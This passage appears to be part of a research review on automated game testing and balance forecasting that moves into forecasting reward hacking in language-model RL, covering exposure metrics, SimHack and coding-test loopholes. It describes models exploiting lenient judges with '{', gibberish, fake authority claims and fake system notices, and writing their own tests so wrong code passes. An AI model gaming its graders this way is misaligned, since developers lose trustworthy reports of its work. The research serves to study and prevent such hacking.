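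Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, built TITAN, an LLM agent that tests games, for two commercial online role-playing games. It completed 95 percent of 20 set tasks, while professional testers completed all of them. But TITAN visited 72 percent of the known game states in one game and 74 percent in the other, compared with 27 and 41 percent for the professionals, who tended to do little beyond the task. It found four previously unknown bugs. About 30 percent of its alarms were false, mostly because it received an imperfect simplified description of the game.

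False alarms were more common in *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026), which describes a set of 30 small games built to test language models. The researchers' software produced 378 candidate bug reports, and human testers rejected 254 of them, about two-thirds. The remaining 124 became the answer key for the test. The best model, a version of Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 of these bugs when it had the design documents and source code, and 44 when it could only play the games.

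Even 60 out of 124 may overstate how well the models find bugs. The candidates came from a language-model tester, so the answer key may lack bugs that such testers tend to overlook. Jiang and colleagues did not score the models on false reports because they considered a missed bug worse for a studio than a report that someone has to throw away. That is reasonable for a few false reports, but less so if two out of three reports are wrong.

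Newer models do much better. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) tested four of them at Riot Games on an unpublished role-playing game, which the models could not have read about. The researchers prepared 48 quests or groups of quests, each in a normal version and a version with a planted bug. The models had to complete the quests and report any problems they saw, without access to the source code.

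| Model | Planted bugs found (of 48) | Reports | False reports | Unplanned bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 36 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 74 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 67 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 56 | 6 | 10 |

The report counts include repeats of the same unplanned bug in different quests. Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per quest, while Luna and Sol had 30, so the comparison between models is not quite fair.

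A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged which reports were correct, using the source code and the list of planted bugs. Its own reports were among those it judged. Language models are decent but fallible judges. In one test listed in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a model judge agreed with human labels 87.9 percent of the time across 20 browser games. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

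These studies count bugs, and few of the bugs resemble exploits. In Maniar and Banatt's test, 37 of the 48 planted faults broke something, and the other 11 were design problems such as misleading directions or early spoilers. Their example of a balance problem is an item that appears 0.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, which makes a quest tedious. An exploit would more often make a quest too easy, and a model that has to finish the quest may not report that it was easy. Astra's record of no false reports is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms it would raise if a studio asked it for exploits.

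Maniar and Banatt's system has two features that could help with an exploit search. The agent took different routes through the game when given different instructions, such as to fight everyone or to avoid unnecessary conflict. Changing the instructions is an easy way to get variety, but it doesn't guarantee that each attempt is new, which RAID tries to do. The system can also turn a successful session into a script that repeats it without a language model. The script checks the state of the game as it runs, so it may keep working after small changes better than an RL agent does. A studio could use such a script to test whether an old exploit still works, although a failed replay might only mean that the script had broken.

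### Speedruns

Speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a game as fast as possible, is closer to a search for exploits. Speedrunners routinely use shortcuts and glitches that the designers did not foresee, and finding them can take decades. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) mentions a glitch in Super Mario Bros. that a speedrunner found 40 years after the game came out.

Fujinuma and colleagues had language models look for fast routes through nine games. In the main experiments, each model had 200 turns to edit a complete list of button presses and see how long the resulting run took. No model matched the human record in any game, and the best model took more than twice as long on average. The scores are finishing times, so they don't show how many exploits the models found.

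The models did much worse when they started from a route that already worked. On one level of SuperTux, a free game similar to Super Mario Bros., seven models started from a slow route of 9,498 frames, and none improved it by more than 12 percent. When models had to find their own route, five out of six finished the level about four to five times faster than they had when starting from the slow one. Learning the intended way to play may hold back human testers in a similar way.

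This handicap disappeared when the researchers gave models many more attempts, up to 200 candidate routes per turn. All four models tested on the SuperTux level then abandoned the slow route, and the best came within 7 percent of the human record. On a level of Super Mario Land, one model came within 3 percent of the record after 220,000 attempts over about 114 hours. A studio that wants a language model to look for exploits should therefore probably withhold the intended solution and allow a very large number of attempts.

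## Experiments that predict play after a rule change

A designer planning to ban a card or weaken a character wants to know what people will play after the change. Forecasting this requires a model of how people choose characters or decks, in addition to agents that search for exploits in a fixed build. The designer also needs a way to check the forecast against what people actually played.

Saravanan and Guzdial (2024) ran the most direct test of this kind in *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes*. They simulated the aftermath of four real bans in competitive Pokémon and compared the results with records of what happened.

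### Four Pokémon bans

Pokémon Showdown is an online game in which two players battle with teams of up to six creatures called Pokémon. Each turn, both players simultaneously choose either one of their active Pokémon's four moves or a switch to another team member. Smogon, a fan-run community, sorts the Pokémon into tiers by how often people use them, and sometimes bans one from a tier.

The simulation has three parts:

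- **Battle agent.** This program plays the matches. Saravanan and Guzdial tried one agent with hand-written rules and one trained by RL. They wanted average players, not experts, because average players make up most of the community and so largely determine what is popular. After 100 battles against people, Showdown's rating system gave the hand-written agent a 49.4 percent chance of beating a random opponent, and the RL agent 42.4 percent.
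- **Team builder.** This program picks one Pokémon at a time, favouring those with a high score. The score is the Pokémon's pick rate (the share of teams that include it) multiplied by the total of its basic statistics, such as speed and attack.
- **Simulator.** This program runs the battles without the banned Pokémon and updates the pick rates after every 1,000 battles. Each case took 450,000 battles, which stood for three months of play and ran in 8 to 14 hours.

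Each simulation started from the average pick rates of the three months before the ban. Saravanan and Guzdial compared the 40 most popular Pokémon in each simulation with the real top 40 of the three months after the ban. For a naive baseline, they took the list from the month before the ban, deleted the banned Pokémon and moved everything below it up one place. They also ran a version of the simulation that started without any data on the metagame.

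| Ban | Naive baseline (correct of 40) | Simulation (correct of 40) | No prior knowledge (correct of 40) | Correlation with real rank changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyurem, December 2021 | 38 | 39 | 14 | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Aegislash, June 2022 | 39 | 40 | 15 | −0.15 to −0.13 |
| Vanilluxe, August 2022 | 37 | 37 | 12 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Blastoise, September 2022 | 37 | 38 | 14 | −0.07 to −0.06 |

The simulation got 92.5 to 100 percent of each list right, which Saravanan and Guzdial describe as high accuracy. But deleting one name was enough to get 92.5 to 97.5 percent right. The simulation got one more Pokémon right than this method did in three of the cases and no more in the fourth.

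Even that small advantage is doubtful. Saravanan and Guzdial chose their scoring formula by testing eight versions against the real later metagame in the Kyurem case, so that case is not a fair test of the formula. Only the version they chose beat the baseline's 38. The version that used pick rates alone tied with it, and the other six got between 33 and 37. In the other three cases together, the simulation got 115 of 120 right and the baseline got 113. The simulation also started from three months of pick rates, while the baseline used one.

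The table's last column concerns whether individual Pokémon rose or fell. With 40 Pokémon, a correlation would need to be about 0.31 to be statistically significant, and none came close. Saravanan and Guzdial concede that their simulated metagame may be distinct, with mostly the same Pokémon but different relative usage.

The simulation looks much better on another measure, the average number of places that Pokémon moved. Its average was off by 0.1 to 2.7 places, while the baseline's was off by 3.0 to 6.8. However, this measure ignores which Pokémon moved, so a random shuffle with the right average movement would get a perfect score. The baseline was also bound to do badly because it never moves any Pokémon by more than one place.

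The published formula suggests why the simulation could not predict which Pokémon would gain. It contains no win rates, because Showdown doesn't track them, so the results of the 450,000 battles did not affect which Pokémon the team builder chose. This would also explain why the two battle agents, despite their different strengths, got the same number right in every case. The formula also leaves out which Pokémon beat which. If Kyurem had been keeping another Pokémon out of play, that Pokémon would gain nothing special from the ban in the simulation. Such indirect effects made rock more popular after a nerf in the earlier example, and they appear in the statistics on League of Legends patches.

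Saravanan and Guzdial tried formulas that included the strengths and weaknesses of different types of Pokémon, but these did worse on the Kyurem case. The version that started with no knowledge of the metagame used win rates and got only 30 to 37.5 percent of the lists right. In a separate test with all bans removed, 80 to 82.5 percent of the Pokémon in its top 40 belonged to the three highest tiers, while sorting all Pokémon by their total statistics achieved 95 percent. A designer launching a new game also has no earlier metagame to start from.

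The choice of cases also favoured the baseline. Saravanan and Guzdial looked for single bans in metagames that had been stable for three months, which makes it easier to attribute later changes to the ban. But little changed after the bans, so the baseline's forecast of no change was nearly right. They mention League of Legends' "Juggernaut" patch as a change that caused a large, unintended shift. A simulation would be more useful to designers if it could predict shifts like that one, where the baseline would presumably fail.

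### Earlier simulations of changed rules

Older work mostly used simulated play to evaluate or adjust rules, without comparing a forecast to a later metagame. *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play* (Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, 2012) proposed measuring how important a part of a game is by forbidding one player to use it. *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods* (Jaffe, 2013) describes an educational card game about fractions in which a simulated player who never played a certain card won only 11.54 percent of games against an opponent who exploited the restriction.

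A designer could use this to find cards that players can't do without, but it doesn't predict the effect of a ban, because a ban takes the card away from both players. Jaffe and colleagues intended the tool to help designers choose the most promising versions of a game, which people would then playtest.

De Mesentier Silva, Fontaine and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta*, had a program look for the changes themselves. They took three Hearthstone decks, one of which won less than 7 percent of its games against either of the others. An evolutionary algorithm then generated sets of changes to the cards' costs and strengths, tested each set in 300 simulated games, and combined and altered the best sets. The measure of imbalance was:

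F = √(4/3 × sum of (w − 0.5)²)

Here w is the win rate in each of the three pairings, so F is 0 when every pairing is even and 1 when one deck always wins in every pairing. The algorithm reduced F from 0.78 to 0.006 by changing almost everything. The changes totaled about 400 of a possible 540 points, with changes to mana cost counting double. When the researchers also rewarded small changes, the total fell to 154 points with nearly the same balance.

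The score of 0.006 overstates how well the changes balanced the decks. With 100 games per pairing, even three perfectly matched decks would typically score around 0.1 by chance. The algorithm tested many sets of changes and kept the one with the best score, which favoured lucky results. When the researchers tested that set again, it scored 0.063, still a large improvement on 0.78.

Nobody checked the result against human play, and de Mesentier Silva and colleagues acknowledge that players often change their decks after a patch. The three decks contained only 64 of the more than 2,000 cards in Hearthstone at the time. A strengthened card could therefore become an exploit in another deck that the algorithm never played.

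Hernandez and colleagues, whose tool searches for settings that produce the match-ups a designer wants, also tested it on a small fighting game. Three kinds of robot fight on a five-by-five grid, controlled by a program that simulates possible future moves before each action. In one experiment, they tried to make every match-up even. After 260 attempts and about 96 hours, two match-ups were within two percentage points of the target, but one robot still won 64 percent of its fights against another. In a second experiment, they tried to create a cycle in which each robot beats one opponent 70 percent of the time, and every match-up came within six percentage points of the target.

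The tool also did something close to reward hacking. Hernandez and colleagues had specified only the win rates, and the optimizer found settings that came close to them but did not fit the intended design. In the game meant to be even, every robot died after one or two hits, so fights were very short. One robot had a special ability that lasted six units of time but was available again after three, which made it almost permanent. The researchers did not test the game on people, and they note that their agents did not play like humans.

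Chess lets researchers test new rules on a game that people already play very well. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess. For each version, it played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. The four versions with the fewest draws also gave White the largest advantage. Two of them let pawns advance two squares more often, one removed castling, and one counted stalemate as a win. At one second per move, White scored 56.8 percent in the more extreme of the two pawn versions, compared with 51.8 percent in ordinary chess (a draw counts as half a win).

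Tomašev and colleagues hypothesize that these differences will carry over to human games. They mention a tournament without castling, held in Chennai in January 2020, in which 89 percent of games had a winner. That result fits the simulation, but the tournament took place before they published, and the percentage means little unless we know how often the same players draw in ordinary chess.

Some of AlphaZero's play would clearly not carry over to human games. In the version of chess where stalemate counts as a win, 37.2 percent of its wins came from stalemate, partly because it often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated. The two results counted equally, so its training did not favor checkmate.

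### Language models that play from a rulebook

*RuleSmith* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which language models play the game while a separate program adjusts its rules. The researchers built CivMini, a two-sided strategy game on a seven-by-seven grid. The Empire has farmers who gather resources and soldiers who fight. The Nomads have faster cavalry and earn resources by killing enemies. A side wins by destroying the other's city or, if both cities survive for 16 turns, by having more points. The program can adjust 12 numbers, including damage, unit costs and scoring, which allows about 19 billion combinations.

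For each combination it tries, two language-model agents play 16 to 64 games. The program then calculates the imbalance:

L = |E − 0.5| + |N − 0.5| + 0.5 × D

E and N are the shares of games that the Empire and the Nomads win, and D is the share of draws. A result of 51 to 49 gives an imbalance of 0.02. The program uses all results so far to choose which combination to try next, and plays more games with combinations that look promising. A full search tested 100 combinations and took about 3,500 games and 40 hours on eight graphics processors.

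Judged by win rate, the search worked well. The Empire won every game under the researchers' initial settings and 11.3 percent under the default settings in their published code. After the search, it won 47.6 percent of 500 new games. Three further searches gave 51.7, 49.3 and 52.7 percent, each over 300 new games. But a search with a different rule for choosing combinations selected a lucky result, as had happened with the Hearthstone decks. Its combination looked perfectly balanced during the search, but the Empire then won 57.7 percent of 300 new games.

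The main agents ran on two versions of a small model, InternVL3.5, but the game also stayed balanced when other models played. With the same settings, the Empire won 50 percent of games between copies of Qwen3.5-9B, 51 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

However, the agents had instructions to attack aggressively and a hand-written strategy guide that gave an exact action to copy for each unit. The models may have agreed partly because they shared this guide. This guidance also makes the agents poor at finding exploits, since they are unlikely to discover a winning strategy such as staying at home and collecting points.

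Equal win rates do not rule out an exploit. If both sides can use the same trick, each may still win half the games, and a designer who looked only at the imbalance score would miss the exploit.

#### The games with human players

Four of the researchers also tested the tuned rules themselves by playing 60 games against each other. The Empire won 32 of them, or 53.3 percent. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent. Reliably distinguishing a 55 percent win rate from 50 percent takes nearly 800 games.

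Three authors also played 120 games against the agents. They won 55 of 60 against the smaller model and 48 of 60 against the larger one. The Empire won 45 percent of the games against the smaller model and 43.3 percent against the larger, which *RuleSmith* presents as consistent with balance. But the human players took each side equally often, so if they had won every game, the Empire would have won exactly half, however unfair the rules were. The games therefore provide little evidence about balance, though they show that the agents were much weaker than the human players.

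### When agents and players differ in skill

The CivMini experiments also measured the effect of using simulated players that differ in strength from the eventual players. The table gives the Empire's win rate over 100 games, with the larger version of InternVL3.5 as the stronger player and the smaller version as the weaker one.

| Rules tuned for | Both strong | Weak Empire, strong Nomads | Strong Empire, weak Nomads |
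|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 51% | 24% | 81% |
| Weak Empire, strong Nomads | 75% | 47% | 91% |
| Strong Empire, weak Nomads | 29% | 6% | 52% |

If the agents play one side badly, the program compensates by making that side stronger. Under rules tuned for a weak Empire player, the Empire won 75 percent of games once both players were strong. A studio could easily make this mistake with a character that is hard to control. If its agents never learn to play the character properly, the program will recommend a buff that makes the character overpowered when skilled players use it.

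The imbalance was much smaller when the rules had been tuned for two equally weak agents. When two strong agents played under those rules, the Empire won 55 percent of games. But CivMini is simple, and the larger model is still far weaker than a person. *RuleSmith* does not establish how large the gap in skill can become before the balance breaks down.

Players of different skill also choose different characters. Jaffe analysed records of PlayStation All-Stars Battle Royale, a fighting game with 20 characters. Weak players chose one character in 14 percent of their games, while skilled players chose it in less than 0.5 percent of theirs. A simulation that only used agents of one skill level would therefore get that character's popularity wrong for players of the other level. Saravanan and Guzdial suggest mixing agents of different skill levels, which seems sensible, but they did not test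 it.

Agents that are too strong cause a different problem. In AlphaZero's games, White's advantage shrank in every version of chess as the thinking time increased from one second to one minute per move. With the most extreme pawn rule, for example, White's score fell from 56.8 to 54.0 percent. Forecasts for club players and for grandmasters might therefore need different settings. Strong agents may also find exploits that people can't use. In a version where pawns can move sideways, AlphaZero won every game as White against the Chigorin Defence, in a small sample at one minute per move. It won by slowly building a long-term advantage, not through a short sequence of moves that a person could memorise. Players who lack that skill might keep using the opening without trouble, so a forecast that it would fail would be a false alarm.

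The skill of the agents may hardly matter when a rule change is large and simple. In *Assessing Video Game Balance using Autonomous Agents* (Politowski, Petrillo and colleagues, 2023), people and agents played five versions of a game about killing bats. The versions differed in the number and speed of the bats, the delay between attacks and whether the player could jump. The order of difficulty was the same for people, trained agents and an agent that pressed buttons at random, which suggests that the order was easy to predict. But the random agent's scores were far from the people's, by up to 91 points in the easiest version.

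A proper forward test would use a game whose designers had made their predictions before people played it. *Designing a mobile game to generate player data* (2021) explains why this is difficult with model checking, an exact method that calculates the outcomes of different strategies by examining every possible state of a game. It can handle no more than roughly ten billion states, and most modern games are too complex. The researchers doubted they would find an existing game that was both simple enough to analyse and interesting enough to play, so they made one, RPGLite. According to *Using probabilistic model checking to balance games*, they balanced it by simulating a community that keeps moving between effective strategies, then released it and collected data from real players.

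Designers may correctly forecast how a game will score on a measure and still not get what they want. In *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games*, Shields, Mawhorter and colleagues (2022) generated fighting games with a program that optimised a written measure of quality, then tested them in a small user study. The games scored well on that measure when people played them, but they did not necessarily give players the experience the researchers had hoped for.

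## Experiments that predict which reward loopholes a language model will exploit

Developers train language models to solve mathematics and coding problems partly by reinforcement learning, with an automatic score in place of a game's points. For mathematics, the simplest scorer is a set of hand-written rules that compare the model's answer with the correct one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that more than 99 percent of the answers such rules accepted were correct, but that the rules rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average. For example, they can fail to treat "180 minutes" and "3 hours" as equal.

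A developer can use a second language model as the judge instead. Such a judge recognises more of the correct answers, but it also accepts some text that isn't an answer. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on examples and then used it to train another model. After about 450 rounds, rewards rose sharply, and the share of correct answers later collapsed. The model being trained had learned to reply with a single "{" or with long strings of gibberish.

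Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned this judge from a model that was less accurate and had similar weaknesses. In tests, the original model accepted replies such as "{" 23.6 percent of the time, compared with 29.5 percent for the fine-tuned version. Yet when they used the original model as the judge in training, the model being trained never learned to exploit it. So a list of what a judge wrongly accepts doesn't show what a model trained against it will exploit.

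### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of the experiments that follow use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RL that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to a project called DeepSeekMath. The policy writes several answers to the same problem, and the judge scores each one, for instance 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

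advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the scores in the group vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of the six has an advantage of about 0.5. If it accepts all eight or none, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

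### Exposure

A pattern such as answering "{" can spread under GRPO only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin therefore multiply the two rates. Their policy writes 256 answers per training step, eight to each of 32 problems, so a pattern's exposure in rewarded answers per step is:

exposure = 256 × p × FPR

Here p is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Suppose one pattern appears in 2 percent of answers and the judge accepts it 61 percent of the time. It is then rewarded 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 times per step. A second pattern that appears in 1 percent of answers and is accepted 90 percent of the time is rewarded 2.3 times per step. The first pattern is rewarded more often, although someone who had tested only the judge would expect the policy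 to exploit the second.

A developer can measure both rates before training. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns on seven judges, using 471 problems for each pairing of pattern and judge. The patterns include "{", gibberish, claims of authority ("the answer is correct" according to "my advanced algorithms"), references to unnamed theorems that supposedly prove the answer, fake system notices, and the words "Thought process:" alone.

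Their policy, a small language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct), almost never produced any of these patterns by itself (19 of 174,760 answers), so the researchers planted them. Before RL, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of these with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) had already shown that even a tiny share of such examples in fine-tuning can lead to reward hacking in later RL.

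Lyu and colleagues then sampled the fine-tuned policies, recorded every pattern's exposure and ran 300 steps of GRPO with the judge as the only source of reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once its successful use had risen by five percentage points in two consecutive checks. The table shows how often the first pattern to reach this threshold was the one with the highest exposure, the highest false-positive rate or the highest production rate (p).

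| Runs | Runs with an exploit | Highest exposure | Highest false-positive rate | Highest production rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Only two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploit had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest production rate, so a forecaster needed both rates. But the 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not independent tests. The false-positive rate alone also did nearly as well as exposure on a simpler task, which was to rank a pattern that the policy exploited above one that it didn't. Exposure ranked the pair correctly 97 percent of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94 percent of the time.

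The six runs with two planted patterns are a stricter test. The patterns together made up only 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers chose pairs for which exposure conflicted with either the false-positive rate or the production rate. Random guessing between the two patterns would get all six runs right one time in 64. However, the researchers used only policies for which one pattern's exposure was clearly higher (in practice, more than twice as high) and dropped a pairing that was too close, so the result provides little evidence about patterns with similar exposure.

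Exposure also helps predict whether the policy will exploit anything at all. With the four judges that Lyu and colleagues studied first, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. They then applied this threshold to nine runs with three other judges. The prediction was correct in eight runs and a false alarm in the other.

The same threshold accounts for the difference between Huang and colleagues' two judges. In the new tests, the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from accepted it on 13 percent. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original judge in one run, the only one in which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92.

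### When one pattern is blocked

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated a main run with a rule that blocked one pattern, much as a game's publisher might ban a card. They recorded their prediction beforehand. In three of the four runs, the first exploit was the remaining pattern with the highest exposure.

A naive baseline that predicts no change in the first exploit would have done almost as well. In two of these runs, the researchers blocked a pattern that had a high false-positive rate but had not been the first exploit, and the first exploit stayed the same. Exposure was meaningfully tested only in the two runs in which they blocked the original first exploit, and it predicted the new one correctly in one of them.

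In the run where the prediction was wrong, the predicted pattern was a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30 percent of the time. But the judge also accepted 26 percent of the starting policy's answers overall. GRPO reinforces an answer only if it scores above its group's average, so the notice gave the policy almost no advantage. Subtracting the judge's average acceptance rate from the false-positive rate separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better, but it still predicted the wrong pattern for this run.

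Blocking the original winning loophole delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar shift between exploits in coding. Their test software had three known loopholes. Once their model was hacking in about 40 percent of attempts, they copied it and blocked a different pair of loopholes for each copy. Within 60 steps, the copies were using the one remaining loophole in 49 to 61 percent of attempts.

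Beigi and colleagues also trained one copy with a correct score for 80 steps, which cut hacking to 3 percent. When they restored the old tests, hacking reached 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. They connect this to the copy's ability to recognise the loopholes when asked, which had not declined. A simpler partial explanation is that the copy was still hacking 3 percent of the time, so it started with a high exposure.

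### Hard problems and later takeovers

Lyu and colleagues trained the policy either on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts, or on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. On easy ones, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became established.

GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers to the same problem are accepted, which may explain the gap. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which might account for part of the gap.

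Exposure predicted only the first exploit, which another pattern sometimes replaced. In one run, the policy first exploited claims of authority, which the judge accepted 61 percent of the time. Once these filled most of each group, the group's average score approached 0.61. References to unnamed theorems, which the judge accepted 90 percent of the time, then scored well above average and became the main exploit. In all six runs where a later pattern took hold, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. False-positive rates therefore matter more for predicting what the finished model will do than for predicting what will go wrong first.

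A pattern can take over later only if the policy still produces it. In a second run with the same two patterns, the policy had already stopped making the theorem claims, and the claims of authority kept their lead.

### How soon exploitation starts

In the main runs, the policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before it reached the threshold. If the number needed is roughly fixed, doubling the exposure should halve the time to onset, and it approximately did. In the line fitted by Lyu and colleagues, onset falls from about step 140 at an exposure of 2 to about step 70 at an exposure of 4.

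They used this line to predict the onset in the later runs. Whenever they named the right pattern, its onset fell within the predicted window, but the windows were wide. One forecast put the onset at step 82, with a window from step 44 to step 153, and the actual onset was step 60. All six runs with two planted patterns reached the threshold before the central forecast.

The line is of little use for a policy without planted patterns. The original policy's total exposure was below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every pattern, so the line predicts a wait of more than 10,000 steps. But Huang and colleagues' larger policy, which also had no planted patterns, needed about 450 rounds. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small policy, on problems with whole-number answers, and larger policies may find patterns that are not on the list.

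A judge's false-positive rate can also rise as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites a judge that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. This matters more for persuasive wrong answers, which a better model can make more convincing, than for a fixed string like "{".

### SimHack: simulating the training run

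Deng, Bie and Ponomareva built SimHack, a simulator that forecasts when a known loophole will take over. They trained two small models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on coding problems in 325 runs. In most runs, the scoring software called a function named run_tests() and accepted the model's own version if it had written one, so a model could write tests that its wrong solution would pass. In 20 runs, a solution could instead earn full reward just by handling the examples shown in the problem.

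SimHack's threshold for onset is half of the sampled attempts, much higher than the one Lyu and colleagues used. The onset depends on the training recipe, which consists of the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate (how far each step changes the model).

The simulator doesn't run a language model during training. It works as follows:

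1. Sample the starting model to estimate, for every problem, the probability of a correct solution, a hack or anything else.
2. Take the next batch of problems in the recipe and draw random outcomes from these probabilities.
3. Weight each outcome by its GRPO advantage and update the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the batch.
4. Continue to the end of the recipe, then repeat the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of onsets.

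In simplified form, the update in step 3 is:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The numbers α and β depend on the outcomes in the batch. α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on a problem, and β transfers the effect of outcomes on one problem to others. SimHack learns these effects by matching its predictions to the behaviour recorded at every step of a few real training runs, called reference runs.

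In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe. They forecast the onset for the larger model under eight recipes, then ran each recipe ten times to check. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85, so SimHack mostly put the recipes in the right order.

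The baseline used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five. Its average error was 23.5 percent and its rank correlation 0.67, which shows how much the onset of hacking varies between runs of the same recipe. One of the eight recipes had zero error for both methods, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold before training ended. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9 percent for SimHack and 26.9 percent for the baseline. SimHack's average score was only slightly better than the baseline's on the more cautious forecast of the step by which hacking will have taken over in a fifth of runs.

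The reference runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, less than three runs of the larger model take. This excludes the sampling in step 1, where Deng and colleagues sampled the starting models 1,024 times on each of 992 problems. That produced about a million answers, roughly the number the larger model produces in 20 average runs. Developers can reuse these samples for every recipe with the same starting model.

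#### Choosing the order of the problems

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four hand-designed problem orders that it predicted would delay hacking. They compared these with four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. In real training, the selected orders delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6 percent on average relative to the ordinary ones. The share of correct solutions before the onset was about 5 percent higher in relative terms.

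People designed the selected orders to delay hacking, and the researchers report no real runs of the designs that SimHack rejected. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the delay came from the simulator and how much from the designs. The loophole remained available throughout.

Some other patterns fit what Lyu and colleagues found. Putting easy problems first led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when there are few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. More attempts per problem could also make hacking start earlier, since a rare hack is more likely to turn up and earn a reward.

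### Why the starting rate predicts some onsets and not others

Deng and colleagues report that the initial hacking rate does not determine the onset of hacking, and a model that hacks more at the start can take longer to reach a hacking rate of 50 percent. This seems to contradict the success of exposure as a predictor, because exposure depends on how often the starting policy produces a pattern.

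Exposure ranks patterns that compete within one run and so share the same judge, problems and learning rate, whereas SimHack compares runs in which those conditions differ. Each SimHack environment has only one loophole, so there is nothing to rank. Lyu and colleagues' own results show that exposure doesn't carry over from hard problems to easy ones, where patterns with exposures several times the threshold stayed rare.

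The AI company Prime Intellect varied the two factors separately in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), which SimHack cites to support the view that starting rates matter. A small model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus for using a particular word. When only the word changed, its starting rate largely determined how fast its use spread. "Forgotten" was in 8 percent of stories at the start and reached half of them in 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3 percent and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent and was in 47.7 percent of stories at step 100.

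The company then kept the word "silver" and varied the difficulty of the visible writing task. The word took between 38 and 77 steps to reach half of all answers. It took the fewest steps when the task was almost impossible, and also fairly few when the task was so easy that the model already had full marks.

The result for easy tasks seems to conflict with that of Lyu and colleagues, whose policy never exploited anything on easy problems. The reward probably explains the difference. Prime Intellect added the bonus to the marks for the task, so a model with full marks could still gain by using the word. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, an exploit earned exactly as much as a correct answer, so a policy that usually solved the problem had little to gain from exploiting it.

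CATCH, a testbed by Shouli Wang and colleagues (2026) for coding RL with built-in loopholes, supports the same account. According to Lyu and colleagues, CATCH shows that how soon hacking begins depends on both the model's initial tendency to hack and how hard the reward is to earn.

### Warning signs during training

Some researchers look for signs, after training has begun, that a model will exploit its reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges that score open-ended answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. They gave a judge one known bias at a time by adding a bonus of 0.5 for answers that contained specific words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. They used each bias with both general instructions and health questions, which made eight settings. The policy exploited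 the bias in six of them, starting between training steps 68 and 478.

They compared these onsets with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer has it. If 10 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.1/0.9) ÷ (0.2/0.8), or about 0.44. Features with lower ratios took longer to spread, possibly because a feature common in good answers spreads along with them. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and the policy started to exploit it only after more than 450 steps.

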